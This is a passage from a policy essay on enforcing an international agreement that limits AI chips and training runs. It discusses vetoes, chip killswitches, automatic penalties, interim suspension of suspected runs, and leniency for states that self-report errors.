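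Supporters of the structure can reply that neither country would join an agreement in which others could outvote it. Each would also run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Either government could then reach its own verdict and leave if it was not satisfied. This resembles the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, where the ultimate sanction was that the other side would stop complying.

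There are several ways to loosen the vetoes:

- If the accused state could not vote, the accuser would decide alone in a council of two. The Council would need more members and majority voting for this to work.
- A panel of experts from third countries could rule on facts, such as whether a chip count matches the register. Its rulings might still not persuade everyone, since many governments did not trust the IAEA's technical judgment on Syria.
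- Each side could install a killswitch in the other's chip clusters, an option that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their text. It would not depend on anyone's vote, but a government could use it as a weapon in an unrelated crisis.
- The agreement could reverse the veto, so that a measure takes effect unless both members vote to stop it.

The last option has a precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections.

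For compute, either government might have the right to suspend named chips in the other's territory for 30 days while inspectors investigated. To discourage abuse, the right could be limited to 10,000 chips at a time, and the government using it could have to pay for the lost use if the inspectors found nothing. At $2 per chip-hour, suspending 10,000 chips for the full 30 days would cost about $14 million, which is a small price for settling a serious suspicion. The accused government could refuse to switch the chips off, but that would be an open breach, and nobody would have to infer it from the accounts.

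### Automatic or discretionary consequences

Automatic consequences have the advantage of not requiring a vote. They would treat an ally like South Korea and an outcast like Syria the same way for the same breach, and a government could not expect to lobby its way out. The 60-day deadline behind the American Unverified List seems to have worked on China partly because it ran on a fixed schedule.

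Software could apply some consequences directly. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes that AI chips report their compliance to an oversight authority at regular intervals. If a chip missed a check-in, the system would limit what the chip could do rather than shut it down immediately. If a broken network cable caused the missed check-in at a hospital, the hospital's work would slow but not stop.

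Discretion allows for circumstances better than a fixed rule, which would treat a deliberately deleted log the same as one lost in a flooded server room. A government facing automatic sanctions over an innocent mistake might also leave the agreement. Hibbs thinks that a working definition of noncompliance might make the Board's decisions less political, but that a very precise one could stop the Board from acting on an unexpected case and show cheaters how far they could go.

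The agreement should probably automate consequences that follow from a date or a count. For example, if a state missed the deadline for supplying serial numbers, inspectors would get access the next day and new chip deliveries would pause until it answered. People should decide whether an explanation is credible and whether a state has broken the limits on training.

### Penalties for failing to explain

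Some governments would accept penalties only for violations. They can point out that, if the 40 percent in the example is anywhere near right, penalties for poor explanations would fall mostly on honest states, some of which are protecting real secrets. But if there is no penalty for failing to explain, a violator has no reason to explain.

The size of the penalty matters, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of it. Suppose a violation costs a state V, refusing to explain costs S, and the other parties have a probability d of discovering the violation later anyway. A violator who answers truthfully pays V. One who refuses pays S now and may pay V later, so refusing is cheaper if

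S < (1 − d) × V

If V is 12 months without chip deliveries and d is 25 percent, S has to be at least nine months to make refusal unattractive. That is a very harsh penalty for a navy that refused only to protect its submarines. If d is 75 percent, three months is enough. Better detection would therefore let the parties treat honest refusals more gently. If detection is weak, they have to either punish innocent parties heavily or let violators benefit from staying silent.

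The calculation assumes governments count only months of lost chips, which leaves out pride, domestic politics and the value of whatever the secret run produced. It still suggests that a token fine for not answering would fail. A sensible penalty would pause new deliveries and increase monitoring, but only until the state answered. An honest state could then limit the damage by finding its records.

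### Acting before there is a verdict

Waiting for a finding is dangerous when a banned run can finish within weeks. Courts often handle the same problem by ordering the parties to keep things as they are while a case continues. In a data center, this could mean stopping a suspicious job and preserving the logs and hardware.

The case against early measures is that a reversible step can still do lasting harm. If the invented site stayed off for 90 days while its operator looked for old work orders, the lost use would cost about $430 million, and its customers might not come back. The accuser would also have little reason to hurry, and could have made the accusation only to get a temporary measure imposed on a competitor's best data center.

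Less drastic measures would avoid much of this damage. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, as Article VII of the MIRI draft allows, to break up a suspected training run without interrupting the chatbot. Powering off should be a last resort among the early measures, and every measure should lapse after a fixed period unless someone produces new evidence. Seizing chips, destroying them and publishing an accusation cannot be reversed, so those steps should wait for a verdict.

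### Honest corrections

Harsh penalties can also discourage states from correcting their own mistakes. Suppose an official discovers that a government's register is missing 3,000 chips because a company misread the form. If reporting the error leads to a noncompliance finding, the official has a reason to keep quiet, and the government has a reason not to look for other errors.

Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a training run above the limits must halt and report it. But the draft would presume the run was an attempt to create superintelligence, and it promises nothing in return for the report. A government that reported such a run at one of its universities would be supplying evidence that could be used to punish it.

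Leniency would also lower the penalty needed for refusing to answer. If a full confession halved the penalty for a violation from 12 months to six, and the chance of later discovery was 25 percent, the penalty for refusing would need to be only three months instead of nine. But cheating would become less risky, because a violator who was questioned could confess and lose six months at most.

South Korea's case shows why the timing of a correction should count. Its government disclosed the laser experiments itself, but admitted the plutonium experiment only after a second set of samples had made denial difficult. The Board welcomed its corrective actions without drawing that distinction. An agreement could waive all penalties for an error that a state reports before anyone asks, reduce them if the state admits the error in its first answer, and give no credit once inspectors have proved it.

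Full forgiveness would suit undeclared chips better than completed training runs that were banned. A state that reports 3,000 chips it forgot to declare can correct the error by adding them to the register. But after reporting a banned run, a state still has the model, and even if inspectors watched it delete the file, they could not be sure it had kept no copy. In that case the state should at least have to hand over its logs and accept closer monitoring of the sites where it could run the model.
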